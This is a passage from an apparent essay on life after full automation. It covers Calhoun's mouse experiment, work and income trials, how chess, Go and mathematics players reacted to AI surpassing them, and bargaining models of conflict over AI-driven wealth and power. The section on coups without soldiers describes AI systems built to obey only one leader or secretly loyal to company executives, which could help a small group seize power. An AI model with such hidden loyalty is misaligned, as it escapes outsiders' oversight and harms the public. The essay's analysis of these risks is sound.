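The mouse population in Calhoun's experiment doubled about every 55 days until it reached 620, then every 145 days, and peaked at 2,200 on day 560. By then, many males had stopped defending territory and some attacked others at random. Mothers abandoned or wounded their young. A group of males Calhoun called "the beautiful ones" did nothing but eat, drink, sleep and groom themselves. No mouse born after day 600 survived, and when Calhoun published *Death Squared* (1973), he expected the remaining mice to die soon.

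Calhoun's mouse experiment doesn't show that abundance harmed the mice, because they were also extremely crowded. At the peak, there were more than 300 mice per square metre of floor. Wild mice that lose a fight over territory can go elsewhere, but these couldn't. Calhoun thought the trouble was that too many adults were competing for too few places in the social order. Laboratories all over the world give mice as much food and water as they want and breed them for generations without anything like this happening. Calhoun had no second pen with the same supplies and more room, so he couldn't separate the effects of abundance from those of crowding.

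The mice went on conceiving for about 300 days after the last surviving birth, but their young died of neglect or injury. This differs from the falling birth rates in rich countries, which some readers see as a parallel, because people there mostly choose to have fewer children and look after the ones they have.

When a colleague of Calhoun's moved small groups of the mice to uncrowded pens, they still failed to form a normal society or breed properly, apparently because they had grown up amid the chaos and never learned how. This is weak evidence about people, who can learn from books and strangers as well as from their parents, but it is a reason to ask how the second generation fares in any new way of life, as well as the first.

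### Why the findings seem to conflict

The refugees gained almost nothing from cash but a lot from work. Cash helped the Germans a lot, and many American pensioners were glad to stop working. Much of this makes sense if people gain most from whatever they are short of. The refugees had plenty of time and nothing to do, whereas the Germans had jobs but little security. The two economists who evaluated the Marienthal programme give roughly this explanation in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). They expect a guaranteed job to help the long-term unemployed most, and a guaranteed income to do more for people without such disadvantages. Unemployed Austrians support both, but support guaranteed jobs more consistently, according to ERA's *Publication Review*.

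This explanation works less well for the American trial, where the recipients were short of money but got little lasting benefit from having more. The explanation would still fit if $1,000 a month was too little to free a household of three from its worries, but that is a guess.

The studies also measured different things. Hussam and colleagues measured depression, stress, self-worth and several other outcomes, but their index had no question about whether life had meaning. In Marienthal, the improvement in shared purpose could have been due to chance. Both experiments therefore support the claim that work makes idle people feel better and more respected, though people often cite them to show that work gives life meaning. Of these trials, the German one, which gave people money, has the best evidence for a rise in purpose.

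The value of a job also depends on whether other people have one. The economist Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy when more of those around them were also out of work. This suggests joblessness would hurt less if everybody shared it. But sharing it was not enough to prevent apathy in Marienthal, where most families were out of work. The two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the Marienthal families were also hungry, and most of them had grown up expecting to work in the mill.

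Stevenson describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food spared American housewives much of their labour in the twentieth century, and how expectations eventually changed. At first the women gained little free time because standards rose too, and in 1965 mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. But much of the work no longer seemed necessary. In 1963 Betty Friedan wrote about the emptiness that many of these women felt, which she called "the problem that has no name". Keynes had noticed something similar in well-to-do wives a generation earlier.

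The problem eased as women took on other roles, and by the end of the century 60 per cent of them were in the labour force, up from less than a third. This is encouraging evidence that people can rebuild their lives after machines take over what they used to do. But it took decades, and many women did it by taking paid jobs, an option that full automation would remove. Stevenson adds that many men who lost their standing as breadwinners have still not found another role that earns them the same respect, and that some also withdrew from their families and communities.

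No experiment can reproduce the condition that matters most here, in which nobody works or expects to work again and customs have had time to adjust. A randomised trial needs a comparison group, so some people must keep living the old way, usually close by. Participants also know when the payments or the jobs will end. Even a trial that paid people for life would recruit adults whose schooling prepared them for work and whose friends still ask them what they do. A child raised in a town where no adult had ever had a job might not feel the lack of one, or she might never develop the habits and interests that let today's pensioners enjoy their freedom. Researchers would have to wait until she grew up to find out.

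## What happened to chess, Go and mathematics when AI overtook people

Many people value a job mainly for the wage, companionship or respect it brings, so studies of pensioners and the unemployed reveal little about losing work that people love for itself. Chess players, Go players and mathematicians are closer examples. Many of them took up the activity as children because they enjoyed it, and machines later surpassed them. Chess players have had almost thirty years to adjust, Go players ten years, and mathematicians about six months.

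### Chess since 1997, Go since 2016

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Computers took longer to beat the best Go players because the game has many more possible moves. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. A year later it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* says such matches are now pointless because the machine wins every time.

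People went on playing chess against each other. Chess.com had more than 200 million registered accounts by 2025, and although many are idle, chess is almost certainly more popular than when Kasparov lost. Little of the growth was due to AI, since a lot of it came in 2020, when people were stuck at home and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* was a hit. But chess engines, the programs that analyse positions, have made the game easier to follow. A bar beside the board shows who is winning, so a beginner can see at once that a grandmaster has blundered.

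Chess was a hard way to make a living before 1997 and still is, though some players now earn well by streaming their games. The prize fund for the world championship match was $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024. Go has been losing players in Japan and South Korea, but that decline began well before AlphaGo.

The games themselves have changed more. Top chess players prepare their openings with engines and memorise the results, sometimes for 20 moves or more. Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013 to 2023, has promoted a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, which makes most of that memorising useless. In Go, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After AI overtook them, the professionals made markedly better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before.

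Lee Sedol took his defeat harder. He retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an opponent he could never beat. He later said he could no longer enjoy the game. AI was probably not his only reason for retiring, because Go professionals tend to peak young and he had fallen out with the Korean Go association. Still, he could have kept earning prize money, so he seems to have lost the meaning of his work but not his livelihood.

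Shin Jin-seo, who became the leading player after Lee retired, was a teenager when AlphaGo won. He trained with programs that no human could beat, and fans know him for choosing the same moves as the programs. Lee had spent two decades trying to be the best Go player there was, but Shin seems to have been content with trying to be the best human player, since he could not hope to surpass the programs.

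### Six months in mathematics

*The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI's ability at about the level of a contest problem. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of dots can be exactly one centimetre apart when n dots are drawn on a sheet of paper. Erdős thought this number could grow only very slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements in which it grows as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that within a week human researchers had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

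In August OpenAI released solutions to ten major open problems. One was a new upper limit on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its public prices. In September the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a $1 million prize question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* from the Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak.

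On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to 372 more problems in over 700 papers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had set its agents about 4,000 problems, so they solved roughly one in eleven. The average solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) cites Proof of Atlas, which counted 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics among those solved.

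One of the October results came close to the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from mathematicians' estimates. It concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, and places all the important ones on a single line. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region beside the line's neighbourhood that became thinner and thinner higher up. The AI excluded them from a strip of constant width. Mowshowitz quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for this. (The Fields Medal is perhaps the highest honour in mathematics.)

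On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, the company's AI. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, but Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. Specialists confirmed the proof by computer the next day, although it was too long for anyone to read.

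### A survey of young mathematicians

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three early-career mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked graduate students and postdocs how they felt about AI in mathematics. (A postdoc is a researcher with a doctorate and a temporary job.) Their paper, *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, draws on 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85 per cent of the respondents were graduate students.

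The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* reports how 266 people answered a question about whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over the last couple of months. Of these, 69.9 per cent said it had fallen and 9 per cent said it had risen.

The 69.9 per cent figure includes everyone whose chance of staying fell, even slightly, so it is not the proportion who plan to leave. Someone whose chance dropped from 60 to 55 per cent counts the same as someone who has given up completely. The sample was also not random. Brandenberger and her colleagues distributed the questionnaire through department mailing lists, conference group chats and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. The researchers describe the result as an informal temperature check.

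The timing probably has the opposite effect. The survey ran from 17 September to 8 October, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI's 6 October release. No respondent knew that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled within two months.

### Losing a career and losing the point

A young mathematician could lose her career because universities stop hiring, or her reason for doing mathematics because a machine does it better. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, makes a similar distinction between the career structure of mathematics and its function, and argues that AI could damage either without harming the other.

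Fear about careers was common in the survey. About 76 per cent of respondents expected AI to make tenure-track jobs, the usual route to a permanent post, harder to get, and 69 per cent worried that funding would move to AI companies. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of computing for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc, and did not trust the administrator to choose well.

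Evidence about meaning is harder to isolate. About 77 per cent of respondents felt less motivated to do research, and 10 per cent felt more motivated. But a student may lose motivation because she no longer enjoys proving things, or because she doubts that proofs will get her a job. Another question gives slightly better evidence. If AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 people said they would be "very unhappy" and 6 "very happy", though some of the 86 may have been thinking of the paper they could no longer publish.

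The two losses are easier to tell apart in the written comments. One person spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, saw AI find a much shorter one immediately, and now considers such proofs meaningless. Another had used AI to answer several research questions and was excited to understand the solutions, but missed the struggle. In Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student describes friends in their early twenties who took up mathematics out of pure interest and are now disheartened. Their discouragement is hard to explain by the job market alone.

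Others in the survey did not think they had lost anything essential. One, who had never cared much about advancing the field personally, wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another thought it was inconsistent to call mathematics beautiful and then give it up because a machine was better at it.

Mathematicians with secure positions are a partial check, because AI is unlikely to cost them their jobs. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his stage of career. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, was less comfortable. He said he felt the rug pulled out from under him when a model twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying"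 that it came from AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Even Alpöge wrote in the announcement that it was natural to feel the loss of "a principal guiding light", though he believed something greater was beginning. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

These reactions suggest that the loss of meaning is real, but milder when nobody's salary is at stake. However, all of these men had made discoveries before AI could. A student of 24 may never get the chance, so she would have reason to mind more than Gowers, even with a guaranteed income for life.

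### What mathematicians think they are for

Jacob Tsimerman makes the bleakest forecast. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he predicts that AI will "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

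Yu Deng, who received the same medal that month, expects AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. People would develop the theories and leave the technical details to AI, and as AI improved, they would count more of the work as technical detail. Mathematicians have coped with computers this way for decades, and in 2014 Jordan Ellenberg compared them to action heroes outrunning a fireball.

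Tsimerman replies that people first said AI would never do mathematics, then that it would never do research, and now say it will never build theories. Events in the months since have mostly supported him. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, AI has already done more than fill in details. However, Alpöge supplied some of the early ideas in the proof himself, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that it is too early to say how far the proof's ideas will apply to other problems.

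Tao himself responds by asking what solving problems was for. In a lecture in July he listed several reasons for doing mathematics and said they used to go together. A person who solved a hard problem also came to understand something and helped build a community of others who cared about it. AI can now produce the solution without the understanding or the community. On this view, a solved problem is a means to other things, though mathematicians never had to say so while only people solved problems.

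The late mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 about an experience, unrelated to AI, that taught him people wanted personal understanding rather than the answers he had thought they wanted. Early in his career he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He explained the ideas behind them much less well, and other mathematicians left the field.

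Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, says in Mint's *Zero-sum game?* that shared understanding was always the real product of mathematics and that published theorems were "residue". He says universities rewarded theorems because they could count them, and that AI has "called the bluff". Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that he became known for settling a classical conjecture, but he thinks the definitions that made this possible were much better work.

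Mathematicians now have a motive to say that the part of their work AI has taken over was never the important part, but Thurston said so in 1994, when he had no such motive. A harder problem for this position is that mathematicians often gained understanding by struggling to solve something. In the survey, one mathematician compared using an AI proof to crossing a bridge between two mountain peaks, trusting every plank but never having touched the rock in the valley and not knowing why the bridge had to be there.

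Mint describes an online post by a doctoral student whose "spiritual crisis" came from the same worry. He feared that mathematicians were becoming spectators. In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Jordana Cepelewicz, who edits mathematics coverage at Quanta Magazine, says that people pose problems mostly for what they will discover on the way to a solution, and that AI models "just skip to the end".

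Litt is more hopeful. He imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can explain any of them. He thinks a mathematician there would be unbelievably excited and would start asking questions immediately. That seems right for anyone who mainly wants to know the answers, but the library would suit the doctoral student less well because he wanted to find them himself.

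Some young mathematicians also doubt that anyone will pay them to explain and absorb existing proofs. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if this "proof digestion" became its main creative task. One respondent suspected that the idea came mostly from tenured professors, and could not imagine anyone funding such work on a large scale.

### Could research become like chess?

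Chess and Go survived because their goals, such as checkmate, never had to be useful. On Suits's account of games, no machine can win one on a player's behalf. Deep Blue's victory ended only the hope of being better at chess than every person and machine, which few players had. Lee Sedol was one of the few Go players with a similar hope to lose.

Some mathematics is already a game in this sense. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, teenagers spend hours on problems whose answers the organisers already know, and AI's success at the same problems hasn't stopped them from entering. Adults could do the same with harder problems, choosing not to look up a proof if they wanted the pleasure of finding it themselves.

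But discovery differs from a game in that only one person or machine can get there first. Two beginners can still play chess however brilliantly an engine plays, but a published proof settles the problem for everyone. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI when Alpöge announced his. If Masullo can fill the remaining gaps, he will be the second person to prove the hypothesis, though he may still teach mathematicians something new.

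Open problems are also slow to replace. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are a limited resource, and that mathematicians have found new ones by struggling with the old. After the Navier-Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies risked shutting down lines of inquiry before they produced new techniques and questions. Some researchers have stopped listing open problems at the end of their papers in case AI companies collect them. AI may well learn to pose good conjectures, but it could then solve those too.

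Mathematicians could try to keep some problems for people, and at least a few would welcome it. One survey respondent would strictly follow a field-wide agreement on the use of AI, but uses it now for fear of falling behind. Such an agreement would be very difficult to enforce because research takes months or years, mostly in private, whereas officials at a chess tournament can search players for phones. Another respondent already believed that colleagues were not truthful about how much AI they used.

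In *Requiem for a Field?*, Peter Woit of Columbia University therefore doubts that mathematics will follow ordinary chess, and thinks it may come to resemble chess in which everyone uses an engine, whether or not they admit it. Correspondence chess is already played with engines. Players take days over each move, and the international federation allows them to consult engines. Nearly every game at the top level ends in a draw, and very few people watch. The remaining players seem to enjoy the analysis, which is perhaps a modest argument for Litt's library.

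Chess and mathematics are also funded differently. Chess professionals earn their living from sponsors, pupils and spectators, who want to see people play. Governments and universities pay for mathematics largely because they expect knowledge from it. According to an essay in Boston Review, mathematicians are paid to play, but they look for a more respectable word, often "understanding", because play does not sound serious. Governments might stop paying mathematicians if they could buy a theorem for $200.

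Under abundance this last difference would matter much less. A mathematician who did not need a salary would not need to publish before a machine did, and could spend ten years on one problem or proof without having to justify it to a hiring committee. Abundance would presumably remove much of the distress in the survey, but not what Gowers felt.

A chess player needs only one opponent, whom a website can find in seconds, but someone who has spent a year understanding a machine's proof would still want the company of other people who care about it. One respondent expected mathematics to have far more results, each known to fewer people, and compared this to the move from four television channels to YouTube, where twenty people may have watched almost nothing in common.

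## Why abundance might not end the fight over control

People who no longer needed a salary would still depend on whoever ran the machines that fed them. Many writers therefore expect countries to fight each other for control of the machines, or a few owners to fight everyone else. Others disagree, because people who have plenty would gain little by fighting.

### The case for peace through plenty

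The engineer Eric Drexler makes the optimistic case in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He imagines two parties that each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only what the other loses. If AI is about to multiply the stock by 1,000, sharing it equally would give each party 1,000 times what it had. If one party took 90 per cent, it would get 1,800 times what it had, and the other would still get 200 times. Drexler argues that, seen from today, 1,800 times is not much more attractive than 1,000 times, and the difference is not worth a war that could destroy everything.

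This depends on how people value wealth. If every doubling is worth the same, as surveys of life satisfaction roughly suggest, an equal share is worth about 10 doublings and a 90 per cent share about 10.8, a gain of 0.8. Taking 90 per cent of today's stock instead of half would bring the same gain. The temptation to take more is therefore as strong as before, and only the potential loss from a war has grown. Drexler acknowledges this feature of the formula in a footnote, but replies that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million.

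He is probably right about most people. But he acknowledges that his argument also requires the parties to make a single decision about the whole expansion. If the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, they would face a series of decisions about modest gains and could quarrel over each one. And he concedes that more resources do little for people who want power over others.

*AGI and War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect more conquest. Much of a rich country's wealth today is in its people's skills, which an invader can't easily seize or use. If machines did all the work, income would come from land, minerals and other property, which an invader can take. In the post's example, the United States could annex Mexico and replace the population with copies of its own AIs, without losing anything it used to gain from trade. Full automation might therefore make conquest more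 profitable, even though everyone would need it less.

### A bargain over 1,000 units

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon built a model that can test both views. He asked why wars happen at all, since both sides could avoid the losses of fighting by agreeing on a settlement beforehand. In his example, two sides have to divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum, which leaves each with $30 on average. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each side more than $30. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and the losses from fighting for A and B equal fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b.

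Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree. They may know things about their own strength that the other side does not, and have reasons to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but cannot reach one because one side couldn't be trusted to keep it after growing stronger. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI makes both problems worse, because its abilities are hard to measure and can improve suddenly. He writes about war between AIs and humanity, but the same reasoning applies to groups of people who each own AIs.

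Suppose two groups have to divide 1,000 units, and one has an AI that is improving faster. If the other group fights today, it has an even chance of getting all 1,000 units or none. If it waits, it will be able to hold only 100. If it values each unit equally, fighting now is worth 500 units minus the cost of the fight, so it fights whenever that cost is below 400.

The weaker group does this even if it never expects an attack. As Fearon explains, a declining power fears the peace it will have to accept later. He thinks this fear is one reason German leaders risked a general war in 1914. Russia was growing stronger and could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it had more power.

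The result changes if people's needs can be satisfied. Suppose x units give the weaker group a satisfaction of x/(x + 1). One unit gives 0.5, ten units give 0.91, and no amount gives more than 1. A guaranteed 100 units gives 0.990. Fighting gives an even chance of 0.999 satisfaction or none, which averages about 0.5 before subtracting any losses from the fight. The group therefore accepts the 100 units, and would refuse only if it were more than 99 per cent sure of winning.

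Needs that can be fully met are an extreme case, and the result depends heavily on how quickly extra units lose their value. The table gives the smallest guaranteed share the weaker group would accept instead of a fight that used up or destroyed nothing.

| Satisfaction from x units | Smallest acceptable share of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| x (every unit counts equally) | 500 |
| Square root of x | 250 |
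| Natural logarithm of (1 + x) | about 31 |
| x/(x + 1) (satiable) | about 1 |

An offer of 100 would prevent a fight in the last two rows but not in the first two, unless fighting caused heavy losses. Drexler's conclusion therefore holds if extra wealth loses its value fast enough, but it isn't enough for a second yacht to be worth slightly less than the first.

Even when abundance makes a small share acceptable, a group may still fight if it doubts it can keep that share. Suppose the share is no longer guaranteed, and the weaker group thinks the stronger one may later take back all 100 units. If fighting itself does no harm, the group with satiable needs should fight when it thinks its chance of keeping its share is below about 50 per cent. If a war would lower its satisfaction by 0.2, it should still fight when that chance is below 30 per cent.

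A group that could still hold 10 per cent by force would not need to rely on a promise. But its strength might keep falling. If it could eventually hold only a tenth of a unit, its satisfaction would be 0.09, and it would have to choose between fighting today and trusting the other side permanently.

The stronger group would have little reason to break its word if its needs were satiable too, because taking the last 100 units would raise its satisfaction only from 0.9989 to 0.9990. The danger comes from a group that wants something without limit, such as rank, territory or galaxies, or that takes the units because it fears a revolt. Most people may not be like this, but one such leader could be enough to break the agreement, and the weaker group might attack merely because it suspected the stronger group had one.

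The speed at which power shifts also matters. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argued that rational sides can often keep adjusting their bargain if power shifts gradually. A sudden jump gives them no time to adjust. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this to states racing to build a superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk that one would attack before its rival succeeded.

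A side that is gaining power can sometimes prevent an attack by giving its rival part of its new strength. In balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. A country ahead in AI could share its chips or its best models. But this would be harder to negotiate than a border, because the AI that one side shares or agrees to restrict may also determine who is stronger next year. Goldstein makes this point about letting AIs improve themselves, since allowing even limited self-improvement still shifts some power.

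### When rulers no longer need people

Both groups in the bargaining example can fight, but most people have little chance of winning a fight against their own government. Their influence comes largely from being needed. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse to shoot, and a government that ruins its taxpayers loses the revenue it depends on.

Rudolf Laine argued in an essay on capital after AGI that people would lose this influence. As Alexander notes in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Laine expected full automation to make today's inequality permanent, but he was at least as concerned about power. Since the Industrial Revolution, strong states have needed skilled and fairly prosperous people, so what was good for the state was often good for them too. Labour-replacing AI would end this. A rich government could easily pay everyone a basic income, so Laine did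 not predict that people would starve, but they would have no way to make the government keep paying.

Drago and Laine (2025) turned this into a general theory in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as workers or taxpayers, and because they can threaten those organisations' hold on power through elections or revolt. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools because educated people earn more. If its revenue came from taxing AI companies instead, building schools would not increase it.

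The intelligence curse would show up in government accounts. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine would take a shift from the OECD pattern towards the Saudi one as a sign that the curse had begun.

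Their first reason explains spending on schools better than spending on pensions. Nobody expects a financial return from a 90-year-old, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on pensions and care for the old, partly because old people vote. A group can therefore keep its share after it stops being economically useful, provided it can still remove the government. In a world of abundance, keeping that power would matter more than keeping jobs.

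### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Drago and Laine compare a future AI state with a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource rather than taxes on its people's work. Their starkest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. Nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is not a very good comparison, because minerals still in the ground have produced no income, and the country has also been through terrible wars.

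The evidence on oil is better. In *What have we learned about the resource curse?* (2014), the political scientist Michael Ross reviews hundreds of studies and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data from 1800 to 2006 and found no tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Andersen and Ross replied that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took their oil industries away from foreign companies. If they are right, ownership of a resource matters at least as much as its quantity.

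Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, report the reverse effect, which fits the idea that rulers concede more when they can no longer live on oil revenue. This offers little comfort about AI, because AI does not run out as oil does.

Averages also hide large differences between oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 a year per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and both had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

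Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced a rebellion that aimed to overthrow the whole system, and they used welfare to win people over. Eibl and Hertog tested this explanation on oil states around the world and found support for it. If it is right, even an autocrat who doesn't need workers may share wealth generously, as long as people could plausibly bring him down.

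Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI. A government could watch everyone closely enough to discover a rebellion early and use drones to defeat it. Once the threat had passed, it could also withdraw whatever it had granted. In the bargaining example, the rebels' chance of winning would fall close to zero, and so would the share they could defend.

The Gulf states are another problem for the theory. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, yet citizens get most of the benefits. The migrants are useful but easy to replace and deport, while the ruling families need the citizens' loyalty. Being needed as a worker has evidently been neither enough to secure a good share nor, for citizens, necessary. This makes the loss of jobs somewhat less alarming, but it is still worrying that most of humanity might end up with the migrants' standing rather than the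 citizens'.

Norway has done best, with an oil fund of more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But it had a stable democracy, honest officials and a free press before it found oil, and the economist Steinar Holden, who advised its finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy it. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, except those that were already fairly democratic. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* describes similar findings but warns that many of these studies have methodological problems.

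Norway is also less like an AI state than its oil fund makes it seem. Only about 30 per cent of government revenue comes from oil, and Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes. Nobody has seen a democracy whose government needed no one's work.

### Coups without soldiers

A small group might use AI to seize power rather than wait for people's influence to fade. Researchers at Forethought, an Oxford organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have examined how this could happen. Until now, nobody has been able to seize power without other people's help. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB were among the officials who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but their troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

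AI soldiers and officials would refuse orders only if someone had built them to. A head of government could use machines that obeyed only him to replace people who might disobey. An AI company's leaders could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves before the army and the civil service bought them. Or a group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade on a scale nobody else could match. None of them would need much popular support, and a leader already in office might not even have to break the law at first.

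The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in a speech that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier (Kaye, *Britain must shape AI future*). Owning computers is very different from ruling a country, and these companies still answer to courts and customers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) accepts that AI might bring superabundance and great freedom. He treats extreme concentration and the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

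One safeguard, according to a participant in the LessWrong discussion *On Owning Galaxies*, is the specification, a document that companies train their AIs to follow. It sets out how the AI should behave, and would not simply tell it to obey every order from the chief executive. An AI that followed it faithfully might refuse to help with a coup, much as the Soviet troops did. But this protects people only if outsiders can check that the AI in use follows the specification they have read. The specification would not protect them against an AI with a secret loyalty or a special version built for a government.

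### Could generosity be cheap enough?

The winners might share because it would cost them so little. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander argues that ordinary people would be fine even under oligarchs. Amodei has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

Soon afterwards, Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grew 100-fold, redistributing 1 per cent of wealth would be enough to keep people without savings as well off as they are now. If it grew a million-fold, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government.

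These numbers make mass poverty look avoidable. They also weaken the comparison with Equatorial Guinea, whose president would have had to give up far more than 1 per cent of the oil money to help his people as much. But most American redistribution goes through a government that voters can remove, whereas donors choose whom they help, and people who live on gifts have to keep the givers happy. Alexander himself takes coups and oligarchy seriously as threats to democracy and freedom. He mainly argues that well-off people should stop worrying about becoming poor.

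A small payment may not keep the peace. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. They also find that payments directly to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments. One per cent of an AI economy might be a fortune by today's standards, so it is unclear whether people would react to it as a small share or a large sum.

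### What could make the promise hold

Property law would give people a claim that does not depend on anyone's kindness. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi proposes letting AIs own property. He thinks people could then live entirely off their investments, even if AIs had no use for their work. He argues that AIs would leave human property alone because seizing it might upset capital markets, including those that protect the AIs' own wealth. The same reasoning would apply to human owners of AI. In his essay *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi adds that even the socialist governments that lasted, from the Nordic countries to China, allowed secure property.

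Some past seizures of property stopped at one group. Henry VIII took the English monasteries' land in the 1530s, and other landowners did not lose confidence in property rights. Many of them bought the land from him, which gave them a strong reason never to return it. If owners of AI could draw a clear line between themselves and people who merely held shares, they might likewise seize the shareholders' wealth without undermining confidence in their own property. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, another LessWrong post, argues that owners must also be able to monitor and defend what they own. This would become harder if AI could easily produce convincing lies about who owned what.

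People could also sell their claims and be left with nothing to bargain with. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* (2026) criticises a scenario in which some people buy up others' shares of the galaxies, leaving an underclass that is rich by today's standards. The post points out that whoever designs the shares can forbid their sale. Democracies already forbid the sale of votes, which would offer little protection if a hungry voter could sell hers for good.

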